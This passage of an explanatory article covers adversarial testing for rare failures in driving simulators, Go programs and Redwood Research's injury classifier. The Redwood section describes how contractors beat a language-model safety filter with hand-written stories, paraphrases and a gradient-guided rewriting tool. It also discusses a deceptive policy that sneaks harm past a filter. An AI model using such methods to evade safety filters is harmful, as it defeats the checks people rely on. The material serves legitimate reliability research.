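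$$p=\sum_x P_{\text{real}}(x)\,f(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{real}}(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over situations that the adversary picks, in which each failure has the weight $w(x)=P_{\text{real}}(x)/q(x)$. So the testers run $n$ episodes from $q$, write $c_i=1$ if episode $i$ ends in failure and $c_i=0$ if it doesn't, and calculate

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c_i .$$

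This is importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased, which means that if the testers repeated the whole test many times, their estimates would average out at the true rate. The one condition is that $q(x)$ must be above zero for every situation that can occur in real use and in which the policy can fail. (The weight of a failure is the same ratio that the ratio bound $a$ caps.)

Suppose one trip in 1,000 is icy. A car crashes on one icy trip in 50 and on one ordinary trip in a million, so its true crash rate is about $2.1\times10^{-5}$ per trip. The testers don't know these crash rates, but they know how common ice is, and they make half of their simulated trips icy.

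| | Icy trips | Ordinary trips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real trips | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share of simulated trips | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of a crash | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Crashes expected in 10,000 simulated trips | 100 | 0.005 |

With 100 icy crashes and no ordinary ones, the estimate is $100\times0.002/10{,}000=2\times10^{-5}$, very close to the true crash rate. If the testers had run 10,000 trips in their natural proportions, they would have had an 81% chance of seeing no crash. They would have needed almost 5 million such trips to see 100 crashes.

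The outcome of a situation $x$ usually depends partly on chance. Uesato and colleagues prove that the error is then smallest when the adversary chooses $q(x)$ proportional to $P_{\text{real}}(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. If $x$ settled the outcome completely, the best choice would be to draw only situations that end in failure, in their natural proportions. Suppose two tracks are equally common, and the car always crashes on the first and crashes 1% of the time on the second. The adversary should pick the first track 10 times as often as the second, even though a crash is 100 times as likely there.

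To do this, they draw a random track and keep it with probability $\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$, where $\hat f$ is the predictor's estimate. The weight is then $Z/\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$, where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{\hat f}$ over random tracks. The probability $P_{\text{real}}(x)$ cancels, so the testers don't need a formula for it as long as they can draw as many realistic situations as they like. Outside a simulator, a large library of recorded traffic might serve the same purpose, although a library of a million recordings will probably contain no example of an event that happens once in a billion trips.

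### Measuring a rate and choosing a policy

The team then asked how many episodes it took for the estimate to fall within a factor of 3 of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

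The savings for estimating the failure rate are 14-fold and 34-fold. These are much smaller than the savings for finding one failure because the adversary has to sample every kind of failure that contributes much to the total, not just the worst few situations.

Even a 34-fold reduction in testing can change which version of a policy a team chooses. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training and tried to choose the most reliable one. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the team couldn't rank them. With the predictor, they chose a version that failed less than a third as often as the one they could expect to choose by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so they couldn't simply pick the latest version.

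### When the adversary looks in the wrong places

The icy example worked because the testers were right about which trips were dangerous. Suppose the car also has trouble when the sun is low. One trip in 1,000 has low sun, and the car crashes on a tenth of those trips, which raises its true crash rate to about $1.2\times10^{-4}$. The simulator can't reproduce glare, so $q$ is zero for these trips. The testers see the same 100 icy crashes as before and report a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, with a margin of error of about 20%, when the true rate is six times that. More testing would make the report more misleading, because the margin of error would shrink while the estimate stayed near $2\times10^{-5}$.

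Now suppose the programmers add glare, but the predictor rates it as harmless, so the adversary picks it for only one trip in 100,000. The condition for an unbiased estimate holds. A crash in low sun has a weight of $0.001/0.00001=100$, so it counts 50,000 times as much as a crash on ice. In 10,000 simulated trips there is about a 1% chance of seeing one. If one occurs, the estimate jumps to 1%, which is about 80 times too high. In the other 99% of tests the estimate stays at $2\times10^{-5}$, six times too low. Over many tests the estimates average out to the true rate, but no single test comes close to it.

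Testers can tell that something is wrong when the estimate jumps, because a single crash accounts for almost all of it. They get no such warning when the estimate is too low, because the margin of error is calculated from the crashes that occurred, and those all have the same small weight.

Uesato and colleagues had several defences against this. A predictor trained on weaker policies tends to overestimate risk, which is safer than underestimating it, and they designed the humanoid's predictor to assign higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data. They also proposed running random testing alongside the adversary and using the random estimate whenever random testing finds several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone, but it helps only if the failures the adversary misses are common enough for random testing to find. At a target of $10^{-8}$ per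 mile, random testing would find nothing, and the testers would have only the adversary's estimate.

The predictor's estimates agreed with very long random tests, of 5 million episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. This agreement is the best evidence that the predictor hadn't overlooked much. Researchers can run such tests when the simulator needs little compute and failures are fairly common. For a policy that fails once in a hundred million episodes, this check would take as much testing as the adversary was supposed to replace.

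Testers also cannot rely on dangerous situations looking dangerous. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that matched human players on average at finding a goal in a 3D maze. An adversary found mazes in which the agents almost always failed, and they kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls. A person listing difficult mazes would be unlikely to include these simplified ones.

### From race tracks to motorways

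Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses probabilities differently to guide an adversary. They used it to examine ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The adversary controls the chance events in a simulated encounter, such as how the pilots respond, and searches for a sequence that ends in a near collision. Part of its reward is the logarithm of each event's probability. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the reward favors more probable sequences. The search gives engineers a plausible accident to study, but not an accident rate, which would require adding up the probabilities of all the other sequences that end badly.

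To estimate a failure rate in traffic, testers need a model of how other drivers behave. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) built one for motorways in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, using recordings of real drivers in Michigan. They kept only fast driving in daylight on dry roads, which left more than 180 million data points, including 14,000 lane changes. From these they calculated how often drivers in a given position change lanes, brake or accelerate, and by how much. Each second, their simulator draws one of 33 such manoeuvres for every surrounding car, using the recorded frequencies as probabilities.

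If all these cars were aggressive, the estimate would be unreliable. An episode's weight is again a product of ratios, one for each altered manoeuvre, so with hundreds of them a few episodes would outweigh all the rest. Feng and colleagues avoid this by altering few manoeuvres. At each moment, their program multiplies the natural probability of each nearby manoeuvre by the estimated probability that it leads to a crash with the car under test. If any product is above zero, the program picks the car whose products have the highest total and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the other cars drive normally. It altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the test car. The approach suits traffic because most crashes involve few vehicles. In 2018, crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of the fatal injuries in American crashes.

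The selected car also keeps some of its natural behaviour. With probability $\epsilon$ its manoeuvre comes from the recorded frequencies, and otherwise from the dangerous ones. A natural manoeuvre can therefore become at most $1/\epsilon$ times rarer than in the recorded data, so with $\epsilon=0.5$ a single alteration can at most double an episode's weight.

The team tested two simulated self-driving cars on 400-metre stretches of road. One, trained by reinforcement learning, crashed in 4.6% of the adversarial tests. After reweighting, its estimated crash rate was one per 1.54 million miles, or about one in 6 million tests. Reaching a 30% margin of error took 23,200 adversarial tests, compared with 141 million tests in natural traffic, a reduction of about 6,000-fold. For the other car, the reduction was about 500-fold. Unlike the 3,100-fold reduction for the humanoid, these figures compare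 the number of tests needed to estimate a rate.

The team also ran the natural simulation long enough to compare results. For both cars, the two methods' crash rates matched within the margin of error. For the car trained by reinforcement learning, so did the rates for each of five types of collision. This is good evidence that the reweighting works. The comparison doesn't test whether the simulated traffic resembles real traffic closely enough, because both methods used the same model of it.

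The estimated probability of a crash is another weak point. The program has no information about how the car under test will react, so Feng and colleagues used standard formulas for driving behaviour as a stand-in. They had built one of their two test cars from the same formulas, which made it an easy case. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), including Feng, warn that the method may underestimate the real car's crash rate if that car is unsafe in situations where the stand-in is safe. They therefore combine several stand-ins and adjust the mixture as results come in.

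The warning applies even though the estimate is formally unbiased. Where the stand-in predicts no danger, the traffic stays natural and crashes are as rare as in real life. Suppose the car trained by reinforcement learning had another kind of crash that the stand-in never predicts, as common as all its known crashes combined. In 23,200 tests there would be only a 0.4% chance of seeing one, and if none appeared, the reported crash rate would be half the true rate. The 141 million natural tests would have included about 23 of them. The method needs fewer tests because it skips those in which the stand-in predicts no danger, so the reliability of its estimate depends on how well the stand-in predicts danger.

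In 2023 the group moved from simulated cars to a real one, in a study published in *Nature*. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the test car drove on an urban and a motorway test track while the cars around it existed only in software. This time the virtual drivers learned their manoeuvres by reinforcement learning. Because crashes are so rare, they would have learned nothing from most of the data, so the researchers removed the long stretches in which nothing dangerous happened before training. The university reports that the method needs 99.99% fewer test miles. The same kind of reweighting keeps the estimated crash rate unbiased, but again only for the modelled traffic.

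### Matching simulated crashes to real ones

A model can reproduce everyday driving and still get crashes wrong, since recordings of ordinary traffic contain few of them. The Michigan group's latest simulator therefore adds human error. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated drivers who each have some probability at each moment of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The group runs the simulation, compares the resulting mix of crashes with real statistics, and adjusts the probability of each kind of error by at most a factor of two. It repeats these steps until the simulated mix agrees with the real one.

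Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with a real rate of 3.00 in Michigan between 2016 and 2021. The rates agree partly because the group had tuned the simulator to match crash statistics. A more convincing test would be to predict something not used in the tuning, such as the crash rate in another city. The group also simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but had no real data to compare them with.

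The group then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed a bug that left the car stuck in a small roundabout whenever another vehicle entered at a particular position, and the developers fixed it. But Autoware was an easy case for estimating rare failures, because at an estimated one crash every 330 miles, plain simulation would also have found many crashes.

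The same project also tested the car on predefined scenarios, including one in which a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk. The car hit the pedestrian in 79% of those cases. The group had chosen the cases to cover various levels of difficulty, without regard to how often each comes up on the road, so testers cannot convert the 79% into crashes per mile. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, makes the same objection to predefined scenarios in general. Such scenarios can show that a car has a problem with pedestrians, and developers can fix the problem without knowing how common it is. But testers can use an adversary's successes to estimate a real-world failure rate only if they know how likely each situation is in real use, or have a model that is accurate about the situations in which the car fails.

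For Autoware, that model has a large gap, because Liu and colleagues simplified the test by bypassing the car's perception and giving it the true position of every object. The simulation therefore could not produce a crash in which the car mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. They also bypassed perception when they tested a real car with the same software on a track, where it had crashes like those in the simulation. They reported no crash rate for the track, so the simulated rate can't be checked against it. The comparison with Michigan's statistics shows that the simulated human drivers crash about as often as real ones, but only a self-driving car's own road record could show whether it would crash as often on the road as in the simulator.

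## Redwood Research's injury filter: few failures in testing, more found by attack

In a driving simulator, a program detects every crash and the testers know how likely each situation is. But when developers test a language model, people have to read the output to decide whether it is harmful, and nobody knows how likely each possible text is. In 2021 and 2022, Redwood Research, a non-profit AI alignment lab, ran the first direct trial of Christiano's 2016 idea under these conditions, in a project that Christiano had proposed.

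### A story generator with a filter

The system that Ziegler and colleagues built reads three sentences of a fan-fiction story and must write a next sentence in which no one is injured. An injury is anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, including illness and death. The team chose injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes because people can recognise injuries without special training.

The policy consists of two models. The generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, proposes a sentence. The filter, a much smaller model, gives the sentence a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the policy discards the sentence and the generator tries again, up to 100 times. A catastrophic failure occurs when the filter accepts a sentence that contains an injury. Contractors served as the catastrophe oracle.

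A filter that rejected every sentence would be perfectly safe, so the team also measured how filtering affected quality. Contractors compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones and said which they preferred. If filtering did not reduce quality, they would prefer the filtered sentence 50% of the time. The system discarded every sentence that scored above a threshold, and the team chose the lowest threshold at which it could still be confident that the preference rate was above 48%. At that threshold, about 0.2%, the system discarded about a quarter of all harmless sentences, but contractors still preferred the filtered sentence in about 49% of comparisons on 5,000 new prompts.

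This strict threshold accounted for most of the reduction in injuries. About 2.4% of the generator's unfiltered sentences contained an injury. With a filter trained without adversarial examples, the estimate fell to 0.003%, about 800 times lower.

Few tasks allow so much caution with so little loss of quality. A story can continue in many ways, so the generator can nearly always find another good sentence. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he would expect caution to reduce performance more on tasks where the policy has to steer towards a particular result. For example, a car that refused a quarter of all safe manoeuvres might never cross a busy junction.

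### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors wrote stories by hand on a web page that showed them the filter's score. They could submit a story if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the stories from the first. The team kept the paraphrases that the filter accepted and had people check them for injuries, which takes much less time than writing new stories.

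For the third round, the team gave contractors a story that contained an injury and a tool for rewriting it. The tool used the filter's gradients to find influential words and listed plausible replacements for each, ranked by how much they lowered the filter's score. Contractors had to choose replacements that kept the injury. In one session logged in the paper, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes.

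After each round, the team trained a new filter on all the data collected so far, for a total of four filters including the original. The team trained each one on 166,210 examples, so any difference between them came from the kind of data, not the amount.

Contractors then attacked the finished filters at the strict threshold. For the main comparison, the team randomly assigned each contractor a filter each day without saying which one it was. The table gives the average number of minutes per successful attack (total time spent on each filter divided by the number of successes), with 95% confidence intervals.

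| | Original filter | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Contractors with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time it took to find a failure, with or without the tool. But contractors with the tool found a failure in the final filter in 26 minutes, not much longer than unaided contractors had needed for the original filter. A modest improvement in the attack therefore cancelled most of the gain from adversarial training.

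The final filter also caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier filters, and the attacks that beat the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Its remaining failures were therefore mostly old ones that training had not fixed, and training doesn't seem to have created many new ones.

### Two misses in 2,447

The team also tested the filters on 100,033 ordinary samples, each with a sentence the generator wrote without any attack. Two contractors labelled every sample, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injuries. The second column of the table shows how many each filter missed, and the third shows the estimated failure rate of the whole system.

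| Filter | Injuries missed | Failures per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3.0 (0–7.0) |
| After hand-written attacks | 3 | 4.9 (0–10.0) |
| After paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 (0–8.0) |
| After tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

Two misses in 2,447 is a miss rate of 0.08%, but the true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval excludes rates so high that two or fewer misses would have had less than a 2.5% chance, and rates so low that two or more would have. If $m$ is the expected number of misses, the upper and lower limits satisfy

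$$e^{-m}\left(1+m+\frac{m^2}{2}\right)=0.025\quad\text{and}\quad 1-e^{-m}(1+m)=0.025 .$$

The solutions are $m=7.22$ and $m=0.242$. Dividing by 2,447 gives an interval from 0.01% to 0.30%, so the highest plausible rate is about 30 times the lowest. The interval for the filter with three misses is 0.03% to 0.36%. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so we can't rank the filters on this evidence.

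Detecting an improvement would have required a much larger test. Suppose adversarial training had fixed half of the original filter's misses and introduced no new ones. On the same samples, the two filters would then differ on about one sentence in 100,000. A standard test for paired results needs at least six such differences, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5% level, which would take about 600,000 samples. The team estimated that labelling 30,000 samples would cost about $10,000, so the comparison would have cost around $200,000 even in this favourable case.

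By that point the labels are a problem, because the two contractors disagreed on 391 of the ordinary samples, more than 100 times the number of misses that the test was meant to count. The four filters missed four different sentences between them, and the researchers thought only one was clearly injurious. The original filter missed that one and the final filter caught it. Both of the final filter's misses were debatable. One implied that a character had been unwell, although he might have been drunk, and the other hinted that somebody had died long ago. Developers need a sharper definition of failure before they can measure a lower failure rate.

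Some evidence suggests that adversarial training really made little difference to ordinary performance. At looser thresholds, every filter missed far more injuries, which makes the filters easier to compare, and the researchers still saw no meaningful difference between them.

The failure rates in the last column depend on a correction like the one in the driving tests. If a story is in the middle of a sword fight, the generator may propose 20 sentences before the filter accepts one, and each proposal is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. Counting mistakes on single proposals would understate this. The team therefore gave each accepted sample $i$ a weight $w_i=1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of proposals for that story that the filter accepts. With $c_i=1$ for an injury and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

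$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weights ranged from 1 to 100 and added up to roughly the number of stories, about 100,000. A single miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate by 100 in 100,000, more than 30 times the figure for the original filter. According to the paper, its intervals are probably too narrow because a few such misses may have gone undetected in the test.

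### Why attackers succeeded so quickly

At three failures per 100,000 outputs, a tester reading random outputs would have to read about 33,000 to find one failure. A contractor with the tool found one in 13 minutes, for about $8 in wages. Most of this advantage came from deliberately searching for failures, since contractors without the tool needed only 20 minutes.

The contractors could also submit sentences that the generator would almost never produce, because they could rewrite the final sentence as well as the story before it. The filter's failure rate is low in ordinary use partly because the generator describes most injuries plainly, and the filter catches plain descriptions. A contractor starts with a plainly described injury and changes one word after another until the filter no longer detects it.

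The contractors had an easier task than a malicious user, who would control only the story. The team gave them this freedom partly for convenience and partly out of concern about deception. Ziegler told Filan that the time needed to find a failure shows how hard it would be for the generator to sneak something past the filter if it wanted to. He also loosely linked attacks to a deceptive policy that waits for a sign that training is over, and the ordinary failure rate to a policy that misbehaves rarely and at random.

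The generator in this experiment had no such intentions, but even its ordinary outputs were unusual because the team had accidentally trained it on only the first part of an alphabetical archive, mostly stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Ziegler conceded that the ordinary test may therefore have covered a fairly specific set of injuries.

### Time to failure as a measure

The time an attacker needs to find a failure is much easier to measure than the failure rate, but it can be a poor substitute. The failure rate and the attacker's success rate are both totals over the same set of failures. The failure rate weights each failure by how often real use produces it, while the attacker's success rate weights it by how often the attacker finds it. If these weights differ, one total can change while the other stays the same.

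Suppose the original filter has two weaknesses. It accepts injuries described in contorted sentences, which the generator never writes but contractors find four times an hour. It also accepts passing references to a death, which cause all three of its failures per 100,000 outputs but which contractors find only 0.6 times an hour. In total, the contractors find 4.6 failures an hour, or one every 13 minutes.

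| What training removes | Time to find a failure | Failures per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 minutes | 3 |
| Just over half of the contorted sentences | 26 minutes | 3 |
| All passing references to a death | 15 minutes | 0 |

The numbers for the two weaknesses are invented, but the second row looks just like Redwood's results. A team that judged filters by time to failure would choose the second row's filter over the last row's, which never fails in ordinary use. To bound the failure rate from a time to failure, the team would again need the ratio bound, which requires knowing how likely contractors are to produce each ordinary failure.

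Time to failure is more useful when the danger comes from attackers who resemble the testers, because it then measures how much effort an attack takes, and 26 minutes is very little. If 100 people attacked the final filter at that rate, the first success would come after about 16 seconds on average. Raising 26 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 12 more doublings, and later doublings may well be harder to achieve than the first.

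The measure is practical for comparing filters because each successful attack supplies a data point. In two weeks of attacks, the team could establish a twofold difference that 100,033 ordinary samples had not shown. That difference was only in resistance to these contractors with these tools.

### Other attackers found worse failures

The contractors mostly produced borderline injuries, such as a hint that something violent had happened the day before. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each filter, without knowing which filter each attack had beaten, and found that the attacks became milder as adversarial training went on. This might suggest that the filters had at least learned to stop the worst cases.

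But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found much worse failures, partly because they searched differently. After about an hour, one of them found a sentence in which a character unmistakably dies. So the failures had seemed to become less severe partly because of the contractors' habits, not only because of the filters. According to Ziegler, the contractors relied on a handful of strategies, and there were almost certainly others.

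The team's later reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022; dmz is Ziegler's username), traces part of the problem to the instructions. The team had told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which is easiest when the injury is barely noticeable. The team also mistakenly gave labellers no "Unsure" option in the final test, so many doubtful cases counted as injuries. The average of 26 minutes is thus the time to find any failure, however slight. Nobody measured the average time to find a serious one, but after the paper came out a researcher produced another serious one in about 40 minutes. The filter gave that sentence a score of 0.1%, well within the range it accepted.

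### The team's reassessment

Redwood had hoped for a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed. In the interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". In the reassessment, dmz said the team's first announcement had been too positive. Random sampling still turned up failures, adversarial training had not measurably reduced them, and serious failures remained.

A follow-up experiment showed that the filter had learned little from the attacks. The team tested it on tool-assisted examples that it had not seen in training. It scored the probability of injury below 50% for over 99% of them, although contractors had labelled most examples of this type as injurious. The filter could still reject many of them at the strict threshold, where a score of 0.3% is enough for rejection. So the training had raised the scores slightly without teaching the filter to recognise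 the injuries. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning the style of text written with the tool. If so, the training had made the filter more likely to reject this adversary's examples, but no more reliable on other text.

The team did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. It had used a small model and only a few thousand tool-assisted examples. It had also updated the filter just once while collecting them, so a contractor who found a trick that worked could keep using it. With frequent retraining, the filter might have learned to block each trick quickly, forcing contractors to look for others. The team also wished it had rewarded contractors for finding severe injuries. These explanations are plausible but untested, because Redwood never repeated the experiment with the changes.

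Nate Thomas, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote that the filter seemed substantially more robust than a model from Dynabench, a Meta project in which people write examples to fool language models. But this was his impression from trying both, and the two models had different tasks.

A deeper objection is that most of the filter's failures were benign in Christiano's sense, because the filter wasn't capable enough to recognize that a sentence implied an injury. A larger model would be more capable and fail less, even if nobody had found a way to prevent malign failures. Ziegler wanted future experiments to use catastrophes that a policy can cause only by acting competently. He also wanted training to use a wider definition of catastrophe than testing, so that a policy that slightly overstepped the training limit would still be safe.

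The team had also tried and failed to replace the human attackers with a language model. Training such an attacker requires rewarding each success, but only a person could judge whether a sentence contained an injury. The team instead rewarded the attacker when two versions of the filter disagreed. The attacker often wrote harmless sentences that one version wrongly rejected, and its attempts were too similar.

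As a general reason for doubt, the paper argues that if an attacker could reliably tell which accepted sentences were injurious, developers could use its judgments to build a better filter. Ziegler later called this somewhat overstated, since an attacker that only guesses where the filter is weak can still show people which sentences to check. Language models trained as attackers now do much of the searching that Redwood paid contractors to do. Redwood next turned to simpler tasks in which a program can recognise a catastrophe, so that an attacker can make thousands of attempts without waiting for a person to read them.

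## Go programs: defences against newly trained opponents

Redwood needed people to judge its results, but in Go a computer can act as the catastrophe oracle because the rules determine who has won. A program that beats every human professional but loses to a very weak player has the kind of flaw that a red team should find, even though losing a game is not a catastrophe.

### A poor player that beats a superhuman program

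Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by occupying all the free points next to them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search examines how the game might continue. The size of the search is given in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

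The adversary was another neural network, trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's reply. To keep it from losing every game, the team started it against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The team's first adversary learned to lure KataGo into passing when KataGo was behind on points, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. By the $3/n$ rule, this puts the patched program's failure rate against this adversary below 0.3% per game. But a new adversary trained against the patched program found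 a much more serious flaw.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end home computers, KataGo still lost 36 games out of 50. Training this adversary took about 14% of KataGo's training compute, or 10% by a later estimate.

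Amateurs still beat the adversary, because it plays badly apart from this trick. The trick is simple enough for people to use. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

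KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw before. A failure rate measured on those three years of games would have been close to zero. Once the trick was public, players used it to beat several other top programs. When opponents can change the deployment distribution by learning about an existing flaw, as they did here, a low failure rate in past use can't show that a failure will stay rare.

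### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of training games from hand-built positions that contained rings. This worked well against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But Wang's team then trained the adversary further against the improved program, for about half as long as before, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

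*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The researchers expected robustness to be unusually easy to achieve in Go, because the programs are far better than any person and an adversary can only make legal moves. They also knew which flaw they had to fix, and people can teach a novice to avoid it.

The table shows how often adversaries beat each defended program. The last column gives the adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the defended program's.

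| Defence | Adversary | Visits by the defended program | Adversary's win rate | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
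| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Next adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Next adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network architecture | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from capturing one back. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and from the new ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, another version of the ring attack was winning three games out of four.

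For the second defence, Tseng's team trained KataGo and an adversary in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The team then trained the adversary against the updated KataGo. Each new version of KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and it also beat the earlier adversaries.

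The fresh adversary, by contrast, won 81% of games at 512 visits after finding a ring attack of its own. Tseng's team had started it from a network that had not yet learned the ring attack, and trained it only against the finished program. Its training took 1,401 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while the defence had raised KataGo's total training from about 21,700 GPU-days to 28,300.

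The nine rounds did give the program some protection. At 4,096 visits, the fresh adversary won only 4% of games, and training it further did not help. The adversary that continued the series still won 59% at that level, so a fresh adversary isn't always the harder test. Its results are more independent of the defender's training, but it starts with less experience. A tester who used only the fresh adversary at 4,096 visits would have thought the program fairly safe.

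The defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The hardened program lost 66% of its games to the version from before the nine rounds when both used 4,096 visits.

The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. This kind of network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge a ring that spans half the board. The team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board directly. By the team's estimate, the program played at top human level with 32,768 visits, but it remained vulnerable to the ring attack. The 467% in the table is high because most of that compute went into the original adversary and the new program had trained only briefly. Adapting the adversary took about three quarters as much compute as training the program.

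Tseng's team suspects that self-play causes the programs' vulnerability, since the architecture has been ruled out. A program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy would choose.

### Why the last opponent predicts so little about the next

In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did rather badly against the program it was attacking. If the team had stopped after one of those rounds, it might have concluded that the program was now hard to beat. But the final adversary beat every version of the program, including those three. The earlier adversaries had apparently failed more because they got stuck in training than because the program was strong.

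Even a perfectly trained adversary can be a poor guide to how safe a policy is. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) show this in *PATROL* with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The policy wins if the choices match, and the adversary wins if they don't. Suppose the policy always chooses tails. The adversary learns to choose heads and wins every game. The policy is retrained to choose heads, the adversary switches to tails, and the policy is retrained to choose tails again. After each retraining, the policy always beats the previous adversary but will always lose to the next one.

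Later versions of KataGo kept beating the earlier adversaries, so the problem was a failure to generalise rather than cycling between strategies. The adversaries built rings of different sizes in different places, with different groups of stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend against every variety by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo learned to handle each variety it met but did not learn this general defence.

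Nobody knows how many varieties of attack there are, but if there were, say, 1,000 and each round dealt with ten, 910 would remain after nine rounds, and the next adversary would need only one. Working through them would be slow, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, describes the same cycle in research on other neural networks, where defences are designed against particular attacks and typically fail against different ones.

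Tseng and colleagues still see some hope because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. A defence built against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might generalise. One way to get variety is to search for many different failures at once instead of training one adversary to win as often as possible. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method of this kind, MADRID, which finds difficult settings for a policy without training an adversary. Finding no failures would be more informative after a wider search.

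### What an equilibrium would guarantee

In matching pennies, a policy can escape the cycle by tossing its coin. It then wins half its games on average, however the adversary trains or plays, because its choices have no pattern to exploit.

This is the policy's half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Let $V(\pi,\alpha)$ be the policy's average score when it plays $\pi$ and its opponent plays $\alpha$. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium $(\pi^*,\alpha^*)$ satisfies

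$$V(\pi,\alpha^*)\le V(\pi^*,\alpha^*)\le V(\pi^*,\alpha)\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ and }\alpha .$$

The right-hand inequality guarantees that no opponent can push the policy's score below $V(\pi^*,\alpha^*)$. This guarantee covers opponents that nobody has trained yet, so the developers don't have to guess what the next adversary will do. The left-hand inequality means that no other policy could do better against $\alpha^*$, so no policy can guarantee a higher score.

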